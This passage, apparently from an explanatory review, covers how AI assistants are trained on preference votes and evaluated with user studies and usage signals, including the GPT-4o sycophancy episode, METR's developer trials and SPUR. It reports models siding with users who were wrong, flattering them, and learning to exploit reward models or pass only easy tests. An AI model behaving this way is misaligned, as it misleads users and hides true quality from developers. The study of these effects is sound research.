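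OpenAI's explanation is an early self-assessment without published data. Several changes went out together, so nobody can say how much the thumbs signal contributed. The first account attributes the problem to too much short-term feedback, while the second attributes it to the combination of changes. The episode also isn't direct evidence about votes from hired annotators. A person who clicks thumbs-up is usually reacting to an answer about their own life, which gives them more reason to reward agreement than someone paid to compare two answers to a stranger's question. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction.

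OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block it, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Do people rate agreeable answers more highly?

Experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that user feedback favours agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models side with users. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, using only posts where the community had decided that the writer was wrong. Eleven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average.

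They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
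|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the supportive answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they trusted the supportive assistant more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

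In the imagined disputes, approval and benefit conflict fairly directly, at least if one accepts the Reddit community's verdict. The live chats are harder to interpret because no outsider had judged those conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions shortly after a single conversation, not what they did afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism and had no neutral version, because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. Their results therefore can't show whether people like flattery or just dislike criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include an assistant that gave several perspectives without taking sides. Its main result is the effect described in the title, which grows over time.

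In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) added a more useful comparison, an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. This was one of four personas they tested with GPT-5.4-mini. Another was objective, putting accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept insisting on another answer. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas, and a language model scored the drafts from 0 to 5.

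| Persona | Correct answers after repeated pushback | Improvement in email score |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 |

Without pushback, all four personas scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test, so they had similar knowledge but handled disagreement differently.

Another 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the personas and rated it out of 5. They gave the objective persona 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. The objective persona also scored lowest for respect. But people didn't rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of test questions. Perhaps current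 assistants are already about as agreeable as people like, and more flattery wouldn't raise their ratings.

The emails improved by similar amounts whichever persona gave the feedback, so this study doesn't show that the agreeable versions harmed people's work. Participants wrote complaints about headphones or noisy neighbours, which most people can probably do without much help. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show whether anyone would prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

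They also can't separate agreement from warmth, since their instructions changed both. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately in their first experiment and found that agreement affected how people rated the answers, but warmth had no overall effect. Agreement is therefore the more likely cause, although Cheng and colleagues studied personal disputes, which are very different from a discussion about plastic bags.

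### A model tuned for the leaderboard

Developers can also try to win more votes by choosing which model to enter. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the public version to its ranking, where it placed around 32nd.

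Choosing the highest-scoring of many private versions of a model, such as those Singh and colleagues counted, is like having an assistant draft 100 answers and show the one with the highest reward. One model's experimental version ranked thirty places above another version, which shows how far tuning can move a score, but no one has published a test of whether the experimental version helped people more.

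### What preference training does well

The repaired version of Wen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that training on preferences can improve assistants. Once the model could see the text, training raised its accuracy by 23 points, even though the reward came from a model of general human preferences that wasn't designed for reading comprehension. The findings above therefore don't show that training on preferences makes assistants worse overall.

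OpenAI's InstructGPT paper also reported gains on measures other than preference votes. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. Some of that gain must come from the examples written by people that OpenAI used before training on votes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the votes.

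These results fit the example of the tap, where moderate training raised the share of successful repairs from 42% to 54%. Most starting models give many plainly bad answers, which voters can recognise. Problems arise when the remaining answers differ mainly in ways voters can't judge.

### Rewards that are harder to fool

One remedy is to reward something a computer can check, such as the answer to a sum or whether a program runs correctly. As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of stand-ins for human approval. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

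However, a computer check helps only with what it tests. The reward that produced the misleading programs was also a computer check, but it used only two easy tests, while the full set had 34 on average. A developer who rewards programs for passing a few easy tests may get programs that pass only those tests.

For requests such as advice, where a computer can't check the answer, developers can write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain and have a model judge mark each item. For the tap, the rubric might give one point for telling the reader to turn the water off, another for asking about the type of tap and another for putting the steps in the right order. Ten padded paragraphs would then score no higher than six clear steps. But somebody has to know what belongs on the list, and Anthropic turned to votes because nobody could write down a rule for helpfulness. An assistant can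 also learn to mention every item without being any easier to follow.

Developers can improve the votes by giving raters more time. In the reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people could evidently find them. Tools can also help raters by splitting a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested these tools on errors subtle enough to mislead people, which are the ones that matter here.

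If developers know which way the votes are biased, they can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. In the earlier example, where voters chose agreement 60% of the time, subtracting 0.41 from the reward for every agreeable answer would keep the share of such answers at 20%. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Developers therefore need a way to tell which beliefs are false. The penalty also doesn't reduce any sycophancy the starting model already had.

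### How much training still depends on preferences

Developers now usually combine several of these rewards. In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described doing this for its reasoning model R1. Fixed rules scored the answers to maths and coding problems, and reward models trained on preferences scored general requests. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them. The table shows the same pattern for the tap, which helped when used a little but did harm when used a lot.

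Preferences therefore probably matter less than they did in 2022 for maths and code, and remain important for advice, explanation and tone, where there is rarely a right answer to check against. In 2026 Shapira and colleagues still called learning a reward from comparisons standard practice, and Arena still supplies developers with voters' conversations. It is hard to be more exact. The GPT-4o update went wrong because of how OpenAI weighted its rewards, but the company's account of the update lists only the kinds of reward it uses, not their weights.

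## What do user studies show that votes cannot?

A developer who trains an assistant on votes and then checks it only with more votes can easily miss a fall in usefulness. A controlled user study is a separate check in which people use the assistant for a task and researchers record how well the task goes. Planorama, RealHumanEval and the comprehension test by Guidroz and colleagues all worked this way.

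A user study can also include people who have no assistant. Votes only compare answers with each other, so they can show that people prefer one answer to another, but not that either is better than using a search engine or asking a knowledgeable neighbour.

### How a controlled study works

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new assistant is better than its old one at helping people repair taps. It could proceed like this:

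1. Recruit the people the assistant is meant for, such as householders who have never repaired a tap. Plumbers would succeed with either version.
2. Use a random draw to give each person the new assistant, the old one or only a search engine.
3. Give everyone the same kind of dripping tap, and let them ask for help in their own words.
4. Record whether the dripping stops, how long the repair takes, what goes wrong, how much effort it takes and how satisfied people are.
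5. Compare the groups, counting everyone who started, including those who gave up or ignored the assistant.

The random draw spreads handy and clumsy people evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences. If people chose their own assistant, the handier ones might all pick the new version and make it look better than it is. Leaving out those who gave up would cause a similar problem, because a confusing assistant would then be judged only on the people who managed to finish the task.

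*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that in studies of AI, people in the group without AI may use it anyway, and a company may update the model halfway through. Researchers can fix the model version in advance and check what people actually used. But a group without any AI is getting harder to arrange because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out, search engines increasingly include AI answers.

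### What to record

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) presents HALIE, an early framework for what researchers can measure while people use a language model. It distinguishes the finished work from the process of producing it, the user's view from an outsider's, and quality from preference, which gives eight kinds of measure. Standard tests use only one, an outsider's assessment of the quality of the finished text. In the tap example, the company would also want to know how frustrating the repair was, which is the user's view of the process.

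Lee and colleagues applied the framework to four models in 1,015 sessions of conversation, quizzes, crosswords, summarising and writing metaphors. Crossword solvers rated TextDavinci, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, as significantly more helpful than the other three. Yet it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it on another. The researchers suspect its fluent wrong answers seemed helpful.

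Ratings were a better guide to performance in the quiz. People using TextDavinci got 69% of the questions right, compared with 48% to 54% for the other models, and they gave it the highest rating for helpfulness. They may have noticed this difference more easily because it was so large.

### Scoring usability and effort

To measure satisfaction, researchers often use the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke developed in the 1980s. Users rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones negative, so the scoring reverses the even ones:

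$$\text{SUS} = 2.5 \times \left[\sum_{\text{odd}}(x_i - 1) + \sum_{\text{even}}(5 - x_i)\right]$$

Here is how someone might rate the tap assistant:

| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It was unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It was easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical support to use it | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions worked well together | 4 | 3 |
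| 6. It was too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It was cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start | 1 | 4 |

The points add up to 33, so the score is 33 × 2.5 = 82.5 out of 100. Researchers compare this with scores for other systems because it isn't a percentage. *A nurse versus a chatbot* gives 68 as the usual benchmark, and *Avenir-UX* (2026) describes a grading scale based on 446 studies and more than 5,000 responses.

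None of the ten statements is about whether the answers were right. A chat assistant's interface is little more than a box to type in, so the assistant can easily score well for simplicity while giving terrible advice. A user who got bad plumbing advice could sincerely give it 82.5 if they hadn't yet noticed the water under the sink.

Pavão, Bastardo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 127 studies of health chatbots for *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents*. They found that SUS was the most common questionnaire but warned that it may miss important qualities such as conversation quality. Only 44 of the studies had people use the chatbot continuously over a prolonged period, so most of the scores reflect fairly brief use.

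The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire fits assistants better. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026), its 16 statements also cover the chatbot's personality, how well it understands people and how it handles errors. The questionnaire still records what users think, so researchers need to measure success separately.

Researchers often measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s. People rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The simplest score is the average of the six ratings. In the full version, people also pick, from each of the 15 possible pairs of aspects, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an aspect is its weight in the average.

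| Aspect | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 2 |
| Poor performance | 20 | 3 |
| Effort | 50 | 4 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 |

The simple average is 210 / 6 = 35, and the weighted score is 670 / 15 ≈ 45. Physical demand lowers the simple average, although it hardly matters when someone is typing to a chatbot. The weighted score, or the separate ratings, may therefore suit chat assistants better.

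A low effort score can mean that the assistant did the hard part well, or that the person accepted a wrong answer without checking it. Reported effort can still reveal bad help, as it did in the experiment with the mismatched adaptive assistant.

### Good advice doesn't always improve decisions

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps people decide how urgently they need medical care. In March 2024, the researchers recruited 600 people in Germany without professional medical training. Each person read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written of their own symptoms, then chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to see advice on that case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and asked them to choose again.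 A correct final choice earned a small bonus.

| Correct choices | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Cases for a doctor | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Cases to treat at home | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

ChatGPT's average was flat, but results for emergencies and for cases treatable at home changed in opposite directions. Based on the percentages, about 22 people in its group had an emergency case, and the number who recognised it rose from 15 to 20. About 123 had a case they could treat at home, and the number who chose to do so fell from 20 to 10. The improvement in emergencies could be due to chance, but the fall in home treatment was statistically significant.

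Interviews with another 24 people, who entered the symptoms themselves, suggest how this can happen. One person was fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. People who couldn't reconcile the advice with what they already believed often decided to see a doctor quickly.

Kopka and colleagues didn't collect votes, but a voter could easily regard such a cautious reply as responsible. Whether it helps depends on what people do next. An unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, while a missed emergency can be fatal, so we can't judge which outcome is better from a single accuracy figure either.

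Testing the models alone would also have given a different impression. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that language models alone made the right choice in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases. The people who saw ChatGPT's advice were right in 54.2%. These figures come from different models and cases, so the comparison is rough. Ada alone got 19 of the 27 cases right (70%), and its users got 64.5% right.

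It isn't clear how much of the shortfall came from people ignoring good advice. The paper reports that 170 people were wrong at first and then got correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 people in the Ada group were wrong at first. Participants in the main experiment read a ready-made reply about somebody else's symptoms and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Today's assistants may well do better.

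Doctors don't always benefit from a capable model either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it didn't clearly do better than the AI alone.

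### When a 25-point lead shrinks to five

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared the scores of models alone with those of people using them on the same questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a popular test for language models. For the model-only scores, they gave GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B the full text of each question 50 times. They also recruited 650 people online, who each answered three questions alone and nine with one of these models. People could ask the model whatever they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

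When the models answered questions alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points if they went straight to the chat and 5 if they first had to try the question themselves. A company choosing between the two might therefore decide that the smaller, cheaper model is good enough.

The lead shrank partly because people leave things out when they ask for help. For example, one question was which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 doesn't round to 500 to the nearest hundred (the answer is 559). Someone who asks only "which numbers don't round to 500?" may get a correct explanation that doesn't pick an option. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations where the person answered wrongly, on questions GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in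 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%.

People also corrected some of the models' mistakes, particularly Llama's. Overall, the chats helped. Among people who first tried a question alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after the chat, and only 10% of right answers became wrong.

Votes on Arena capture part of this, because visitors write their own prompts and can penalise a vague reply. But Arena doesn't record whether the visitor ended up with the right answer. ChatBench does, though only for exam questions that the researchers chose.

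Chang and colleagues also tried replacing the people with a simulated user, a copy of GPT-4o trained on the real conversations. On new questions, its results correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.63 when the assistant was GPT-4o and 0.65 when it was Llama. Testing Llama without any user gave a correlation almost as high (0.61). Before this training, the simulated user made too few human mistakes, so its results greatly overestimated how well people would do. Simulation could make these studies cheaper, but it still needs real users' conversations for training and isn't yet a reliable replacement.

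### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge how much an assistant helps even after many hours of use. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

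Over 246 tasks, AI made the programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results are equivalent to:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Measured time | 119 (margin of error 102 to 139) |

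The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks randomly chosen to allow AI happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for the programmers' own estimates of difficulty reduced the difference to 19%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the programmers' deep knowledge of large, complex projects left AI less room to help, so beginners or people starting a new project might have had a different result.

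The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. But they misjudged AI's contribution, perhaps because nobody can do the same task afresh both with and without AI.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

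METR considers these figures unreliable and believes AI probably helped more than they show. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it, so the tasks where AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speedup of about 20% using deliberately generous assumptions about what was missing.

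People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May 2026, the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier results. The survey and the trial covered different people, so the difference between their results doesn't prove that respondents exaggerated. But after the first study, METR (2025) had already concluded that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust lesson than the slowdown.

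### How many people a study needs

Suppose 60% of people can fix the tap with the old assistant, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the study's power) of finding the difference if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

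The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.7$, this is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 350. Smaller improvements need far more people, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| Rise in success | People per group, 5% risk | People per group, 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 80 | 130 |
| 60% to 70% | 350 | 600 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,470 | 2,490 |

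The last column uses the stricter limit that the 2026 guidelines recommend for new claims about cause and effect.

If each repair takes 20 minutes, two groups of 350 will need about 233 hours in total, while 700 votes at ten seconds each would take about two hours. Studies using skilled workers cost much more. The 246 tasks in METR's first study took about two hours each at $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in pay.

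Researchers can recruit fewer people by measuring each person more than once. Kopka and colleagues had everyone choose both before and after seeing the advice, and calculated that they needed 540 people to detect a rise from 59% to 67%. With separate groups, the formula gives about 570 people in each.

Another option is to give each person several tasks. Ten tasks from one person provide less information than ten from different people, because someone who is good at one repair is probably good at the next. If $m$ is the number of tasks per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results, the total number of tasks has to grow by a factor of

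$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If each person does ten tasks and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The company would then need about 665 tasks per group instead of 350, but only 67 people per group to do them.

Very small studies can detect large effects. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that AI agents significantly sped up five people trying to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. The sample was too small to show whether the speedup held in every field, and participants knew when they had AI, which may have influenced how they worked.

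*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that such studies should aim for a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, rather than for statistical power. This is a good way to find out why people get stuck. But when two assistants' success rates differ by ten points, results from a handful of people could easily favor the wrong one.

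### Objections to user studies

Assigned tasks can be artificial. People in ChatBench answered exam questions for ten cents each, and may have cared less about the answers than someone with a real problem. METR avoided this by using programmers' own work, but the programmers could then hold back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI. METR is now considering fixed tasks for future studies. The two designs have different weaknesses, so a finding is more convincing if it appears in both.

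Models also change faster than researchers can test them. The slowdown METR found applied to tools from early 2025, and newer ones were in use by the time the second study began. Researchers can keep their tasks and procedure and rerun them when a model changes, as a company would have to do anyway before replacing its assistant. Findings about people may last longer than findings about particular models. For example, users will probably still leave out details when they ask for help, even if assistants get better at asking for them.

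Writing and emotional support have no correct outcome to record, but researchers can often measure something relevant. Lee and colleagues recorded how long people took to write a metaphor, how often they asked the model for ideas and how much of its text they changed. People changed TextDavinci's suggestions the least, but they finished fastest and made the fewest requests with an older model, Davinci. For emotional support, researchers could ask how people feel a week later, or whether they made a phone call they had been dreading. These measures are incomplete, since a person might feel better because they avoided the call, and researchers may disagree about which to use.

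Satisfaction also matters in itself. Some of the programmers in METR's study found work with AI less effortful, and someone might sensibly accept slower work if it is less tiring. If a study recorded only time, this would look like a failure. Recording success, time, effort and satisfaction separately lets people decide which they care about.

### When a vote is enough

Votes can settle questions about what people like. If a company wants to know which of two greetings sounds friendlier, or which of two wedding toasts guests would prefer, it can show both to the intended audience and count the votes. A trial with hundreds of people would waste money.

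The company needs a user study to claim that its assistant saves time, prevents mistakes, helps people understand their test results or is better than no assistant. It also needs one to find out whether people rely on wrong advice, because they can't report a mistake they haven't noticed.

Many decisions call for both votes and a user study. A company that can't afford to run a user study on ten possible models could use votes to discard the plainly bad ones and then study the rest. It shouldn't study only the two with the most votes, because when several models get similar votes, the most useful one may be in fourth place.

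## Can everyday use supply a better signal than votes?

A user study follows a few hundred people through a set task, but people also use assistants for real tasks every day. The company running an assistant can see what users type, click and copy, and whether they come back. Researchers call these traces behavioural signals. They come from people who had a use for the answer, and some appear only after a person has tried the advice.

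### What people leave behind

| Signal | What it records | Who supplies it | One way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | An opinion of an answer | People who choose to click | A pleasant wrong answer can earn a thumbs up |
| Rephrased request | A second attempt at the same question | People who still hope for an answer | They may have changed their mind about what they want |
| Correction | What the person thinks is wrong | People who notice a fault and explain it | The person may be mistaken |
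| Copied or edited text | Which text someone took, and what they changed | People whose task involves text or code | They may copy it only to look at it elsewhere |
| Abandoned conversation | When the messages stopped | Everyone, eventually | The person may have succeeded or given up |
| Return visit | Renewed use | People who need help again | The first answer may have failed |

When someone leaves after one reply, it's unclear whether the reply helped. Three people might ask how to fix a dripping tap, read one reply and leave. One fixes the tap, one gives up and calls a plumber, and one is interrupted and forgets about it. The company's log looks the same for all three. Copying is ambiguous too. In RealHumanEval, programmers copied least from a model that saved them about a minute per task.

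### How SPUR scores a conversation

Because single signals are so ambiguous, researchers have tried to judge satisfaction from everything a user writes. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called SPUR, developed at Microsoft and Purdue University. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. For each one, it lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
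2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons, 100 at a time, into a rubric with ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. It carries the rubric from each batch into the next.
3. GPT-4 checks a new conversation for each sign. If a sign is present, it gets 1 to 10 points for its likely effect on the user's overall satisfaction. Otherwise it gets 0.

If $s_i$ and $d_j$ are the points for the two kinds of sign, the score is

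$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i - \sum_{j=1}^{10} d_j$$

which can run from −100 to 100.

Suppose an assistant tells someone to replace the washer in a dripping tap. The person politely replies that their tap has a cartridge instead. The assistant apologises and explains how to change a cartridge. The person writes "Great, thanks!", asks whether to turn the water off first, and leaves after the assistant says yes. GPT-4 might apply the rubric for Microsoft's Copilot assistant like this (the points are invented):

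| Sign | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "Thanks" | +7 |
| Positive feedback | "Great" | +5 |
| Follow-up question | Asks about the water | +4 |
| Polite correction | Mentions the cartridge | +3 |
| No frustration | No angry messages | +5 |
| Irrelevant information | First answer didn't fit the tap | −4 |
| Other fourteen signs | Treated as absent | 0 |

The total is 24 − 4 = 20. Half of the positive points come from "Great, thanks!", which counts as both gratitude and positive feedback because the two categories overlap. GPT-4 is also instructed to treat the assistant's replies only as context for the user's messages. The score will be 20 even if the cartridge instructions were wrong and the tap still drips the next morning.

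### How accurate the estimates are

Lin and colleagues built the Copilot rubric from about 400 rated conversations and tested how well SPUR predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of others. They also tested it on three collections of conversations with task-based systems, such as a booking assistant. They scored the predictions from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines precision (the share of predictions of a given rating that are right) and recall (the share of conversations with that rating that the method finds).

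| F1 score | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 without a rubric | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Reward model | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |

The reward model's F1 score of 52.7 must be a misprint, because F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall. The paper gives these as 43.6 and 52.0, so the true F1 score is at most 47.8.

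The reward model's poor results matter because it learned from human preferences. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models learn an outsider's view of an answer rather than the view of the person in the conversation. That is plausible, but they tested only one reward model, which is now old. Reward models also learn to compare answers to the same prompt, not to judge which of two conversations on unrelated subjects went better.

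SPUR is only modestly better than simpler methods on Copilot, where a linear regression on a numerical summary of the text scored 73.3. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) retested SPUR on the other three collections with a neutral category added. All but one of SPUR's twelve results were between 32% and 57%, but SPUR wasn't designed to recognise neutral conversations.

Models seem to estimate user satisfaction better when the question is broken into smaller ones. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model asked directly how satisfied a user was did worse than always guessing the average rating. Asking it about eight narrower qualities, then fitting the answers to people's ratings, cut the typical error to about half that of guessing the average, leaving about a quarter of the variance unexplained. But the share of factually correct sentences was a poor guide to satisfaction, so even a perfect estimate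 of satisfaction wouldn't show whether the answers were true.

### Complaints in the next message

Thumbs also miss many complaints. Lin and colleagues found that, during a week of Copilot use, people gave more of their positive feedback through thumbs and more of their negative feedback in writing.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this written feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations, taken from Arena's early data and from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. Most of the feedback they found was negative. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in the Arena data and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and in nearly all messages from the fifth on.

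These rates don't mean that most users are unhappy, because anyone who got what they needed from the first answer and left never wrote a second message. The Arena conversations also came from an earlier set of feedback examples. And the researchers counted requests for missing information, such as asking for a label on a chart axis, as negative feedback.

SPUR can count the same messages as positive, because its Copilot rubric treats curious follow-up questions and polite corrections as signs of satisfaction. Both readings can be reasonable, since someone who corrects an assistant has found a fault but still expects useful help. A company could therefore report rising or falling satisfaction from the same log, depending on how it classifies these messages.

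Automatically detecting feedback adds errors. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some users also praised models for complying with harmful requests, so a developer who trained a model on all praise could reward such compliance.

### Does training on complaints help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints make good training data. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, after showing it the complaints. For comparison, it also wrote new answers to randomly chosen requests without seeing any follow-up messages. They then trained two smaller models to imitate these answers. MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better on both.

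| Training data from WildChat | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Answers rewritten using complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using complaints helped on the short questions, but on the long ones it did worse than using random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from copying a stronger model.

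GPT-4 graded both tests, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that model judges can miss the benefit of feedback. The researchers planted faults in good answers to 500 difficult requests. For example, they changed a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only inactive ones. Models then revised the answers with or without feedback about the fault. The researchers repeated this with real complaints, and another model checked whether each revision had fixed the problem.

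| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

As expected, the models fixed more faults when someone pointed them out. A model judge then compared the revisions made with and without this feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed a planted fault, the judge preferred it 80.9% of the time for the smaller model but only 54.6% for the larger one. The rest of the time, it chose the faulty answer or called a tie. So a model trained on complaints could improve in ways that a model judge would miss.

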